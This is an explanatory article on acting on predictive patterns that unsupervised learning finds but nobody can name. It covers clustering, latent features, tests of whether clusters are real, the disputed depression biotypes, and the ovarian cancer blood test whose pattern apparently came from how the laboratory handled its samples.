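# Acting on Machine-Found Patterns That Nobody Can Name

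## What is an unnamed feature, and how does an institution come to act on one?

Unsupervised learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for structure in unlabelled data. Its algorithms sort patients or shoppers into groups, or reduce hundreds of measurements to a few new ones. Some of these groups and measurements predict outcomes such as who will default on a loan or return to hospital within a month. Often nobody can say what the group or measurement represents. The hospital or bank then has to decide whether to use it anyway or wait until someone works that out.

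Some firms already act on unnamed features. In 2025, the payments company Stripe announced a model, trained on tens of billions of transactions, that captures "hundreds of subtle signals" about each payment. Stripe listed none of them in the announcement, but it reported that its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers in bulk, rose by 64%. Doctors already order a prostate cancer test that relies on features an algorithm found in biopsy images.

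An *unnamed feature* is a cluster, direction or score that an algorithm found and that matches no concept people have a word for. People confuse this with an *unexplained feature*, which may or may not have a name but predicts the outcome for reasons nobody knows.

### How algorithms make features

*Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (Love, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, uses mammograms to explain the difference between the two. In supervised learning, a teacher shows the learner a scan, asks whether it contains a tumour, and then gives the right answer. In unsupervised learning, nobody gives an answer, and the learner groups the scans by how they look. The groups may or may not correspond to tumours. Love treats the two kinds of learning as ends of a scale. The tumour label is one more column in the data, and a method is more supervised the more weight it puts on predicting that column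 over all the others.

*Clustering* assigns a group number to each row of a table in which each row is one case. With k-means, the best-known algorithm, the user chooses the number of groups in advance. The algorithm places that many centre points among the cases, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

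*Principal component analysis* takes in the same table and gives back a few new columns, each a weighted sum of the old ones. If the original measurements are x₁ to xₚ, a component is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

and the algorithm picks the weights that make z vary as much as possible from case to case. (The squared weights have to add up to one, since otherwise it could make z vary more just by inflating them.) Each further component does the same job among the sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones. A component is a *latent feature*: nobody measured it, and it exists only as a calculation on things that people did measure.

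An *embedding* model converts the record of one case, however irregular, into a fixed-length list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists. In *CARTA*, Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu (2026) convert a raw card payment, including the merchant name, into 16 numbers. Medical records need more compression. The model in *Transformer patient embedding using electronic health records enables patient stratification* had to handle 34,851 different medical codes.

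Many modern embeddings come from *self-supervised learning*, which trains a network to fill in hidden pieces of raw data. The numbers inside the network then serve as the embedding. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) did this at Revolut, a digital bank, with the histories of 26 million customers, which contained 24 billion events, including payments, taps in the app and messages. Training hid each entry with a probability of 15%, along with some whole events, and the network had to predict them from the rest. The training data had no labels showing which customers were a good risk. As Love points out, language models learn the same way, with the next word as the hidden piece.

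### From discovery to a phone call

Suppose a hospital has the records of 10,000 patients it sent home last year. Its analysts run each record through an embedding model and get 64 numbers per patient. They then use k-means to group the patients into four clusters, which they call A, B, C and D because they have no descriptive names for them. This is the discovery step, and the data so far don't include which patients came back to the hospital.

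For the prediction step, the analysts look up which patients returned within 30 days. Across the hospital, 800 did, or 8%. Cluster C holds 1,500 patients, of whom 270 returned, or 18%. Of the other 8,500 patients, 530 returned, or about 6%, so patients in C come back almost three times as often as everyone else. A doctor looks through some of their charts and can't see what they have in common. Their ages and diagnoses are mixed.

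To act on a feature, an institution also needs a decision rule. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what people mean when they ask for understandable models, gives the example of a spam filter, where the model outputs a confidence level that a message is spam and the rule discards every message above some threshold. The hospital's rule might be to assign each new patient to the nearest of the four centres on the day of discharge and have a nurse phone everyone assigned to C. Based on last year's figures, the nurse would call 15% of patients and reach 34% of those who later return. The nurse would also call 1,230 people who would not have returned even without a call. Those figures describe patients nobody had phoned, so they don't show how much the calls would help.

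The analysts first used labels at the prediction step, when they looked up the returns, so finding cluster C was unsupervised but the phone-call scheme as a whole was not. The real systems also add labels at the prediction step. Chandrahas and colleagues build their 16 numbers without any fraud labels, then freeze them and use a few labels to fit a simple model that predicts fraud from them. On one public dataset, this model needed only 1% of the labels to beat the same kind of model trained on the raw columns with all the labels. On another, a fully supervised model still did better than the embedding. At Revolut, the labels are records of who defaulted within the first 12 months.

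The line can blur when labels also help shape the feature. Ostroukhov and colleagues tried adjusting 2% to 4% of the network's weights to fit each task, which for credit scoring meant using the default labels. This improved their measure of how well the model picks out the rare defaulters by 10% to 20%, depending on the size of the network. In *Readmission prediction via deep contextual embedding of clinical concepts*, the published study closest to the invented hospital, researchers split heart-failure patients into 20 groups with k-means and then calculated the average number of readmissions in several of them. But their embedding came from a network built to predict readmission, so labels had already shaped it before the clustering began.

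The steps can also run in another order, with a score selecting patients before they are clustered. *Development, Validation and Deployment of a Real Time 30 Day Hospital Readmission* describes a readmission score that has been in live use in Maine's health information exchange, a system through which hospitals share records. The researchers clustered only the patients whom the score had already marked as high-risk. They were surprised that the largest group consisted mostly of younger adults without chronic disease. They concluded that a single follow-up programme for everyone at high risk would probably fall short, so the clusters bear on what to do for the patients the score has selected.

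### Unnamed, unexplained, opaque

"We don't understand it" can describe at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a feature has no name yet because nobody has tried to find one. Netflix groups its viewers by taste. *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are 'Garbage' for Predicting Taste* (Morris, 2016) quotes the company's vice-president of product as saying it put those three things "in the garbage heap". According to BuzzFeed News, Netflix has found more than 2,000 "taste communities". One of them likes both *Making a Murderer*, a true-crime documentary series, and a stand-up special by the comedian John Mulaney. The pairing is odd, but a person who knew both shows and watched what else the group watches might well find a name for the group's taste.

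In other cases there may be no human concept to find. Film ratings again give the everyday example. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe a method that takes in a mostly empty grid of viewers and films and gives back some 20 to 100 numbers, called factors, for every viewer and every film. To predict how a viewer will rate a film, the program multiplies each of the film's numbers by the viewer's matching number and adds up the products. In the basic model that is the whole prediction:

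predicted rating = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_f p_f

where the q's belong to the film, the p's to the viewer, and f is the number of factors. On Netflix data the two strongest factors were easy to read. One ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, the other from quirky independent films to formulaic hits. But a factor may also be, in the paper's words, one of the "completely uninterpretable dimensions", and it enters the sum just like the others. Nobody can prove that a factor matches no concept. All an analyst can report is that people looked and came back without one, so from the inside this case is hard to tell from that of the Netflix viewers.

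Other features have names, but nobody can explain them. Xian, Smoller and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised characterization of 100,272 EHR patients identifies high-risk groups and comorbidities*, found that being diagnosed with high blood pressure at a younger age predicts higher mortality, even after adjusting for current age and sex. Any patient can understand what "age at diagnosis" means, but Xian and colleagues write that the mechanisms linking early onset to premature ageing "remain poorly understood".

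Naming a pattern doesn't explain it. Suppose a nurse at the invented hospital reads fifty charts from cluster C and notices that most of the patients went home with more than ten prescriptions. The cluster now has a name, but we still don't know whether these patients come back because of side effects, mixed-up doses, or the illnesses the pills were for.

Finally, a model can be *opaque* even when all its inputs have names. Xian and colleagues also trained a program to guess patients' ages from their diagnoses and the dates when each began. Its guesses were off by about three and a half years on average. The program uses a large collection of decision trees, each correcting the ones before, and no one could follow a single patient through all of them by hand. The researchers could identify which diagnoses mattered most, including high blood pressure. This summary helps, but it leaves out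 most of the calculation.

The hospital's phone rule is the reverse of this. Anyone can follow the instruction to call if the patient is in C, but nobody understands what C is. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a common notion of transparency that requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. It notes that this requirement rules out some models with "anonymous features", however simple their arithmetic. Using a simpler model can reduce opacity, but it won't explain what an unnamed input means.

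### The vocabulary of testing

*Out-of-sample testing* means checking a predictor on cases that were not used to build it. The hospital could set aside 2,000 of its records at random, use the other 8,000 to form the clusters and pick out the risky one, and then check whether about 18% of the held-back patients in that cluster also return. This catches patterns that were flukes in the 8,000 records, but not a flaw that all the records share. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical photo collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A program that calls everything orange a basketball will do very well on held-back photos from the same collection.

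*External validation* is the harder test, in which the same predictor is applied unchanged to cases from another place, time or team. Xian and colleagues sorted 100,272 patients from a research network of several hospitals into 70 clusters, and marked nine as high-risk because their members had heavy burdens of disease. They then applied the same clusters to about 100,000 patients at the University of Washington. Patients in the nine high-risk clusters had 4.21 times the odds of death of other patients, or 2.65 times after adjusting for age and sex. Seven of the nine were individually associated with higher odds of death. The other two had only 22 and 2 patients in the new data, too few to tell.

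An *artefact* is structure that comes from how people collected or processed the data rather than from what they meant to study. A much-publicised blood test for ovarian cancer was suspected of relying on one in the early 2000s. The same patient records contain another example. At first, women seemed to develop diseases earlier than men in almost every category. But the women in the data had also seen doctors more often, about 100 times on average against 86 for men, and each visit is a chance to receive a diagnosis. Once Xian and colleagues allowed for the number of visits and the age at the first one, most of the differences disappeared, and in most of those that remained, men developed the disease earlier.

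*Distribution shift* is a change between the data used to build a predictor and the data it receives in use. It can happen when a nearby hospital closes and its patients start arriving, or when the laboratory buys a new machine. The cluster centres stay fixed while the patient data changes. Banks have the same problem when products and habits go out of date, which is one reason Ostroukhov and colleagues trained on only 25 months of customer history, from 2023 to 2025, although they could have used older data.

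A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about something else, such as race or the hospital a patient attended, without naming it. A feature can carry this information even when the corresponding column was left out of the data. The embedding that Xian and colleagues used was not given patients' age or sex. Yet of everything they tested, age had the strongest statistical association with its first principal component and sex with its second, and the site where a patient had enrolled was clearly associated with both. *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (2026) describes models whose designers withheld demographics and treatments. The designers warn that the pattern of measurements (which tests a patient got, and when) still reflects each site's habits and may also reflect disparities in care. They had not yet checked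 how well the models work for different groups of patients, and they write that this must be done before any deployment.

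## How can anyone tell whether a cluster or latent feature is real?

The invented hospital got four clusters because it asked k-means for four. It would have got four even if its patients had varied continuously, with no gaps between groups. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2019) points out that many clustering algorithms produce clusters from any data, and that researchers often overlook this.

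### Two groups in an even spread

Take a large number of points spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no groups among them. The variance of an even spread (the average squared distance from its mean) is its length squared divided by 12, which here is 1/12. If the user asks for two groups, k-means cuts the line in the middle. Each half is an even spread of length 1/2, so its variance is (1/2)²/12 = 1/48. The split has therefore reduced the variance within groups by

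1 − (1/48) ÷ (1/12) = 1 − 1/4 = 75%.

If data points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an analyst could truthfully report that two groups account for three quarters of the variation, even though the data contain no groups. Dividing the same points into four groups raises the figure to 94%. A bell curve, which has a single peak, gives 64% when cut in two. By comparison, if half the points lay between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1, two groups would account for 99.6% of the variation.

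Groups like these can even help predict outcomes. Suppose a patient's position on the line measures how ill they are, and the chance of returning to hospital rises steadily from 0% at one end to 16% at the other. Overall, 8% return, as at the invented hospital. The rate is 4% in the lower half and 12% in the upper half, so patients in the upper "cluster" return three times as often, much like those in the hospital's cluster C. That ratio makes C useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that C's patients are a separate type.

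### Null models, resampling and new data

Clustering always reduces variance somewhat, so the analyst needs a *null model* to estimate how much reduction to expect when there are no groups. Dinga and colleagues fitted a single two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution to their data, with the same spread and correlation between the two axes. They drew random samples of the original size from this distribution, ran the same clustering on each, and recorded the best score each time. The p-value is the share of these samples that score at least as well as the real data. One of their scores was the *silhouette*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when cases lie close to their own group and far from other groups.

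A low p-value means only that the data don't look like one bell-shaped cloud. The evenly spread points scored 75% and the bell curve 64%. With enough points, this test would give a low p-value for points spread evenly along a line, which have no clusters, because an even spread isn't a bell curve. The analyst also has to compare the data with other shapes that have no groups.

*Resampling* checks whether the clusters survive small changes to the data. The analyst leaves out some cases, repeats the procedure, and counts how often pairs of cases end up together both times. The usual measure, the *adjusted Rand index*, is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. If an earlier step picked the measurements to cluster on, the analyst has to repeat that step too, because it may be the unstable one.

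Stability and the existence of groups can come apart in both directions, as Dinga and colleagues note. Drop a tenth of the points on the line at random and k-means will still cut it near the middle, so almost every point keeps its group. (Spread the points evenly over a square instead, and a vertical cut is exactly as good as a horizontal one, so a few missing points can change the whole grouping.)

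Another test is *replication* in new data. Analysts can externally validate the original clusters, or rerun the whole procedure on the new cases and see whether the same clusters appear. Replication filters out chance findings, but false clusters can also replicate. A procedure that splits evenly spread points down the middle would do the same to a new set of them, and a batch effect that recurs in the new data would produce the same false groups.

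### Kleinberg's theorem

It would help to have a clustering rule that everyone could agree was the right one. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that three modest-looking requirements already rule each other out. He considered any rule that takes the distances between cases and returns a grouping, and asked for the following:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number, as when kilometres become miles, leaves the grouping unchanged.
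- *Richness*: every possible grouping of the cases is the answer for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: if cases in the same group move closer together, or cases in different groups move further apart, the grouping stays the same.

Suppose a rule for grouping three patients meets all three requirements. By richness, there is a set of distances S for which the rule puts each patient alone, and a set T for which it puts all three together. If we multiply the distances in T by a number large enough that each one exceeds the matching distance in S, scale invariance requires the rule to keep the patients together. But we could also get these enlarged distances by starting from S and moving the patients further apart, so consistency requires the rule to keep them separate. The rule can't do both, so no rule can meet all three requirements. The same argument works for two or more cases.

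Useful clustering is still possible under the theorem, because a rule can meet any two of the requirements. *Single linkage*, for example, starts with every case alone and keeps joining the two groups whose nearest members are closest. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it fails to meet richness, as does k-means, since a user who asks for four clusters can never get three. If it stops once the next gap is wider than a set distance, such as ten kilometres, it fails to meet scale invariance. Consistency is also open to dispute. Suppose the members of one large group all move closer to each other by gathering at two separate spots. A sensible rule might now report two groups instead of one, which would violate consistency.

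Kleinberg's result rules out a universal clustering rule with all three properties, so an analyst has to choose which property to give up and say why. Groups can still exist under this result. The points at the two far ends of the line, for example, form two groups on any reasonable view.

### Why a rotated factor fits just as well

Unsupervised learning cannot recover the separate latent factors behind a set of data, such as the lighting and camera angle behind a set of photographs, without further assumptions about the data or the model. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), contrary to what many researchers had hoped.

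The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Say that z₁ is a patient's anxiety and z₂ is a loss of pleasure, and that together they determine everything in the patient's record. Now define two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Here u₁ is something like overall severity and u₂ is the balance between the two complaints. Each has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for variables that jointly follow a bell curve, zero covariance means independence. So u₁ and u₂ also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Geometrically, switching to u₁ and u₂ turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them, but the cloud of patients is round, so it looks the same after any turn.

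Anxiety and loss of pleasure can be calculated back from severity and balance, so any model that generates records from the first pair can be rewritten to generate exactly the same records from the second. Data from more patients therefore can't show which model is right. Locatello and colleagues extended this to independent factors that don't follow bell curves. Stretching each factor into a bell curve, rotating the factors together, and then reversing the stretch produces new factors with the same distribution as the old ones, even though each new factor mixes all the old ones.

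Extra assumptions can show which axes are the original ones. If the factors are evenly spread and the analyst knows that the measurements are weighted sums of them, the data points fill a square or another parallelogram, and its edges reveal the original axes. A few labelled cases, such as patients whose anxiety a doctor has rated, can also identify the axes.

The result also does no harm to prediction. If a patient's risk is az₁ + bz₂, it also equals

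[(a + b)u₁ + (a − b)u₂]/√2

and the forecast is identical for every patient. A hospital that only wants to know whom to phone can use either pair. The trouble starts when somebody treats one of the computed features as a thing in its own right, gives it a name, and looks for a drug that acts on it.

### The depression biotypes

Psychiatry has run into most of these problems with depression. A doctor can diagnose it when a patient reports at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients may share only one symptom. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (2016), Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues looked for subtypes in brain scans. Their full dataset covered 1,188 people, but they derived the subtypes from 220 patients at two sites, all of whom had failed to improve on at least two antidepressants.

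The researchers scanned the patients at rest and measured how closely activity rose and fell together in each pair of 258 brain regions. Of the roughly 33,000 connections measured per patient, they kept fewer than 200 that correlated with symptoms. They then used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds a weighted sum of the connections and a weighted sum of the 17 symptom ratings that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. One such pair of sums was related to loss of pleasure and slowed movement, another to anxiety and insomnia. The two connection sums gave each patient a position on two brain-based axes, and a clustering algorithm sorted the positions into four "biotypes". Because symptoms had guided the choice of axes, the discovery step was not purely unsupervised.

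The biotypes seemed to matter for treatment. The researchers had scans of 124 patients who then received five weeks of transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to the brain through the scalp. Improvement, meaning a drop of more than 25% in symptom score, varied widely:

| Biotype | Patients treated | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 16 | 25.0% |
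| 3 | 41 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 27 | 29.6% |

When 50 patients also had a second scan four to six weeks later, 90% fell into the same biotype as before. This is reassuring about the measurement, but it doesn't show that the biotypes are distinct groups. People sorted into "tall" and "short" would also stay in the same group for a month, even though height has no gap in the middle. Drysdale and colleagues urged caution and called the four biotypes "just one, initial solution".

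Dinga and colleagues applied the same method to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. At first it seemed to work even better, with canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 and a p-value below 0.0001 from the standard formula. But that formula doesn't account for the researchers having already selected 150 of 37,675 connections for their correlation with symptoms. So the team shuffled the symptom ratings among patients and repeated the whole procedure, including the selection, 1,999 times. The shuffled data produced correlations just as high, and the corrected p-values were 0.64 and 0.99. In patients held out of the fitting, the correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

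The reason is that both studies had too few subjects. Textbooks recommend 10 to 42 subjects per variable for this technique, and both studies had about 1.3. With so many weights to adjust and so few subjects, the method can find a match between almost any two sets of data.

The evidence for the clusters was no stronger. Three clusters scored best on both measures, but samples with no groups in them often scored just as well (p = 0.45 for the variance-based score and 0.19 for the silhouette). Leaving one person out of the procedure was enough to rearrange the groups.

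The original biotypes could still be real. The Dutch patients were less ill, had filled in a different questionnaire, and came from four scanning sites, and Dinga and colleagues did not test the link with magnetic stimulation. They also acknowledge some indirect evidence from the original study, in which 92 further patients were assigned to biotypes from their scans alone and had symptom profiles resembling those of the first 220. That would be hard to explain if scans and symptoms were unrelated. In *Canonical correlation analysis for identifying biotypes of depression*, a commentary on the dispute, Mihalik, Adams and Huys (2020) add that the method was so prone to overfitting that a real association could hardly have reached significance. Shuffled data already scored about 0.99, so real data could hardly score higher. The Dutch study is therefore strong evidence against the procedure but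 only weak evidence against subtypes.

Grosenick and others from the original team replied by rerunning the analysis on their 220 patients with a penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting. Mihalik and colleagues report that the typical correlation in held-out data rose from around 0 to 0.85. This restored the evidence for a link between scans and symptoms but left open whether the original axes or the four clusters would reappear.

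The group next studied a larger sample of 328 patients from a single site. *Assessing the Generalizability and Stability of Biologically Based Subtypes of Depression* (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2022), a conference abstract, reported a different set of axes, for depressed mood, loss of pleasure and insomnia, and all three held up in held-out data. It again reported four subtypes, this time statistically significant, which again differed in their response to magnetic stimulation. The full paper, *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (2024), gives the continuous axes and the subtypes equal prominence in its title.

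For *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024), Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues scanned 801 patients at rest and during tasks. They reduced each scan to 41 measures of circuits that earlier theory had linked to depression, then ran the null test that Dinga and colleagues had proposed. Six clusters passed, with p = 0.016. In one cluster, 64% of patients responded to the antidepressant venlafaxine, a higher rate than in the others.

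The silhouette for those six clusters was only 0.065, while the Dutch study's clusters failed the same test with a score of 0.34. Raw scores can't be compared across studies, because dividing up a cloud of points with no real groups gives a fairly high silhouette in two dimensions but one close to zero in 41. Still, 0.065 means that the six groups overlap heavily, and many people changed groups when Tozzi and colleagues repeated the clustering without a random fifth of the patients (adjusted Rand index 0.35). Clusters based on resting measures alone did not beat the null model, and neither did clusters based on three sets of resting-scan measures from earlier biotype papers.

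The most informative study so far, *Comparing Data-Driven Subtypes of Depression Informed by Clinical and Neuroimaging Data* (Hannon, Jarukasemkit and colleagues, 2025), applied six published subtyping methods to the same 2,276 people with depression in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Two methods used symptoms, two used brain structure and two used brain activity. Each was fairly stable under resampling, with an adjusted Rand index between 0.36 and 0.89, and most did better than a null model. But the average agreement between methods was 0.006, so a person's subtype under one method was almost useless for predicting their subtype under another.

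Researchers still keep reporting new subtypes. *Heterogeneity of brain functional connectivity, transcriptome, and neurotransmitter profiles*, which drew on 829 patients, reports two, one with unusually weak connections between brain regions and one with unusually strong ones. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reports three, found in two separate datasets. Ma, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards precision psychiatry*, also found three, but from metabolomics (measurements of the small molecules the body produces), and checked them in a second group of people. Liu and Guo (September 2026), in *Connectome Gradient‐Based Subtyping of Major Depressive Disorder*, divided 1,067 patients using a different summary of brain connectivity.

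These results don't strictly contradict each other. A library can sort its books by subject or by size, and both arrangements will be stable and almost unrelated. But several incompatible clusterings are already stable and beat a null model, so meeting those two criteria isn't enough to show that a study has found *the* subtypes of depression.

### Natural kinds or stable prediction?

Philosophers call a grouping a *natural kind* if it reflects the structure of the world and not just the interests of the people who made it. Water, in the sense of H₂O, is a standard example. Chemists can expect what they learn from one sample to hold for the next. In 2023 the philosopher David Watson argued that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". Tom Sterkenburg disagreed. Mollema (2024) reconstructs the exchange and disagrees with both in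 *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*.

Sterkenburg's main objection was that the crucial step comes before the algorithm starts. Somebody has to decide how to measure the difference between two cases, and that choice determines whether the algorithm finds the natural kinds. He also argued, citing Kleinberg's theorem, that clustering has no clear criterion of success. Watson replied that such choices are part of the algorithm, as they are in supervised learning, and that he had meant only that clustering is an essential component of any effort to identify natural kinds. As criteria of success, he suggested stability and how well clusters generalise.

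Mollema thinks Sterkenburg asks for too much. A rule can fall short of the mathematical ideal and still help scientists get closer to identifying a kind, and whether a given group is a kind is an empirical question. But he also thinks Watson claims too much. People call all sorts of liquids "water" even though they contain a good deal besides H₂O, so everyday sorting follows what is useful to a community of speakers and need not match chemistry. Mollema would therefore accept Watson's use of the word "kinds" but not "natural".

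The depression studies support Sterkenburg's worry about inputs. Hannon and colleagues traced the disagreement between methods largely to the input measurements. Average agreement was 0.005 across different inputs and 0.23 across different algorithms. The evenly spread line counts against Watson's criteria, because its two halves are stable and generalise perfectly but are not distinct kinds. His more modest claim still holds, because clustering can propose groups for other evidence to confirm or reject.

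A hospital deciding whom to phone mostly doesn't need to know whether cluster C is real. If C is just one region of a continuous distribution, and next year's patients come from the same distribution, about 18% of those in C will still return and the calls will still go to the right people. Doctors already work this way with high blood pressure. Blood pressure varies continuously, and they have moved the cut-off as evidence came in. The hospital does need the return rate to hold for patients whose data weren't used to find the cluster.

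But if prediction is all that matters, there may be no reason to keep the cluster. On the line of patients whose risk rises from 0% to 16%, someone at 0.49 has a true risk of 7.8% and someone at 0.51 has 8.2%. A forecast based on the two clusters gives them 4% and 12%. Dinga and colleagues make the same point about the biotypes, where a slight move across a boundary could change a patient's predicted chance of responding to treatment from 80% to 20%. They recommend using the underlying scores instead, which also let doctors adjust the threshold later. Mihalik and colleagues suggest testing which version predicts better.

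Drysdale and colleagues had run something close to that test. Brain connections alone predicted the response to magnetic stimulation with 78.3% accuracy, and adding the biotype raised this to 89.6%. This is the best argument for keeping the categories, but it comes from cross-validation within a single group of patients. The researchers then tested only the combined version on 30 new patients. It did about as well as before, but without testing brain connections alone on those patients, they couldn't tell whether the biotype still improved the prediction.

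A natural kind would be more useful to an institution that wants to apply its findings beyond the population it has tested. If the patients in C all had the same undiagnosed disease, a hospital in another city could expect its own cases to behave similarly, and a drug company could look for a cure. If C is only a convenient grouping of one hospital's patients, the other hospital has to check the return rate for itself.

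## Can a pattern predict well and still be an artefact?

The invented hospital mainly needs its cluster to keep predicting for new patients. In 2002, a blood test for ovarian cancer passed a similar check almost perfectly. Two years later, statisticians who had examined the data concluded that much of the pattern could have come from how the laboratory handled its samples.

### Five numbers from a blood sample

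Doctors find more than 80% of ovarian cancers at a late stage, when about 35% of patients survive for five years, compared with more than 90% of women diagnosed at stage I. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) hoped to detect early cases from a small blood sample. Most of the team worked for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the National Cancer Institute, and two came from Correlogic Systems, the company that made the software.

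They used a mass spectrometer, which fires a laser at a dried sample and times how long the charged molecules take to fly down a tube. Lighter molecules arrive first. The output, called a spectrum, is a list of about 15,200 mass-to-charge values (roughly, molecular weights), each with an intensity that reflects how many molecules arrived.

The team had 100 training samples, half of them from women with ovarian cancer. A *genetic algorithm*, a search method that imitates natural selection, began with many random sets of 5 to 20 values. To score a set, the software plotted each woman as a point using only her intensities at those values, grouped nearby points into clusters, and checked how well the clusters separated the women with cancer from the others. It repeatedly kept the best sets, recombined them and scored the results. The software used the diagnoses to score the sets but not to form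 the clusters, so the method mixed supervised and unsupervised learning.

The winning set had five values: 534, 989, 2111, 2251 and 2465. Together they separated the training samples perfectly, although nobody knew which molecules they belonged to.

The researchers then tested the pattern on 116 new samples without knowing the diagnoses. It correctly classified all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I, and 63 of the 66 women who didn't have cancer. Of the women it flagged, 94% had the disease, compared with about 35% for CA125, the usual blood marker, on the same samples.

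Petricoin and colleagues were still trying to identify the molecules, but they didn't think the test had to wait. They proposed that the pattern itself could be used for diagnosis, "independent of the identity of the proteins or peptides", and that this might be a new way of doing diagnostics.

### One woman in 2,500

There was a problem with screening that had nothing to do with the unidentified molecules. Petricoin and colleagues put the rate of ovarian cancer among the women likely to be screened at about 1 in 2,500. Suppose 250,000 of them take the test, and it finds every cancer and correctly clears 95% of the healthy women. It flags all 100 women with cancer. It also flags 5% of the other 249,900, which is 12,495 women. The share of flagged women who have cancer is

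100 ÷ (100 + 12,495) = 0.8%.

The study's 94% figure came from a group in which 50 of 116 women had cancer. In the general population, more than 99% of women who tested positive would be healthy, and the next steps after a positive test can include surgery.

For even half of the positives to be right, the test could wrongly flag at most 100 of the 249,900 healthy women, a specificity of 99.96%. A study with 66 controls can't show that, because a test that wrongly flags 4% of healthy women still has about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 66.

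Petricoin and colleagues acknowledged that close to 100% of positive results would have to be correct in ordinary practice. They thought the test might suit high-risk women sooner. Naming the five molecules wouldn't have changed this arithmetic, which applies to any test for a rare disease.

### What the spectra contained

The team posted its spectra online, along with those from two further experiments. For the second dataset, the laboratory ran the same 216 samples on a different chip, the treated surface that proteins stick to before the laser hits them. For the third, a robot prepared 253 new samples. This let Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) check one experiment against another in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*.

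They found it odd that the original study's software had answered "new cluster" for 16 of the 17 controls with other conditions, such as endometriosis, fibroids and arthritis. That answer meant a point was near neither the cancer group nor the unaffected group. Petricoin and colleagues counted these 16 women among the 63 correct results because the software hadn't called them cancer.

When Baggerly and colleagues laid all 216 spectra side by side, the 16 stood out at a glance. The cancer and healthy samples looked much more like each other than like these 16, which closely resembled the spectra from the second dataset. The statisticians checked whether someone had posted the wrong files and found no identical spectra in the two sets. They concluded that the laboratory had changed its procedure before finishing the first experiment, perhaps by switching chips. The software had probably detected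 this change.

Without those samples, the pattern still correctly classified 47 of 50 controls (94%) as cancer-free, so the headline figure hardly changes. But the study no longer has evidence that the test could tell ovarian cancer from endometriosis or arthritis.

The problem was worse in the third dataset, where two values, 2.79 and 245.2, were enough to separate all 162 cancer samples from all 91 healthy ones. Both values lie at the bottom of the scale, where the detector mostly records noise from the chemicals mixed into the sample. The lightest amino acid has a mass of 75, so a signal at 2.79 can't come from a protein or a piece of one. Sorace and Zhan had independently reported the same separation in *A data review and re-assessment of ovarian cancer serum proteomic profiling*. Chance could hardly have produced it in 253 samples, and Baggerly and colleagues took it as evidence that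 the laboratory had processed the two groups differently.

The patterns also did not carry over from one dataset to another. The second and third datasets used the same type of chip, but the five values chosen using the second did not separate cancers from controls in the third. A single value, 435.46, correctly classified 238 of the 253 samples in the third dataset but was no use in the second.

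A third research group had selected 18 values from the second dataset and found that they perfectly separated the cancer samples from the others in the third. *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (Baggerly, Coombes and Morris, 2007) explained that this meant little because 18 values chosen at random did almost as well. If a laboratory handles all the cancer samples differently, the whole spectrum can shift, and nearly any handful of values will reflect the difference.

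Thirteen of the 18 chosen values also reversed between the two datasets, with higher readings in cancer patients in one and in healthy women in the other. Genuine markers shouldn't reverse, while values unrelated to cancer would reverse about half the time. A fixed rule could not have worked on both datasets with so many reversals. The third group later said it had not carried out the analysis as its paper described.

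### The original team's reply

The original team replied in a commentary subtitled "Producers and Consumers", complaining that outsiders were drawing conclusions about experiments they hadn't run. The team argued that readings at very low masses were unreliable because the machine hadn't been calibrated for that range. It also said the laboratory had placed cancer and control samples in random positions on each chip, which should rule out a handling difference. Any remaining structure at low masses might then be real biology, since scientists knew little about such small molecules.

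Baggerly and colleagues agreed that nobody should diagnose patients from low-mass readings, but pointed out that the original team's own patterns had used them. Baggerly's group had used the region as a negative test, to see how well a classifier did where it ought to fail. By December 2004, the original team's website stated that the samples in the third dataset "were *not* randomized", so that the team could study the effect of the robot. The original paper had also described cancers and controls as intermingled, and the team's reply didn't address the 16 samples that plainly weren't.

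The original team also urged its critics to look at newer data from a more precise spectrometer. For that experiment, the laboratory had run all the controls before all the cancer samples, and a machine fault had mostly affected the later samples. The team responded that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise the experiment. That answers a charge of carelessness, but if every cancer sample runs after every control, no analysis of those spectra alone can separate the effect of cancer from the effect of running late.

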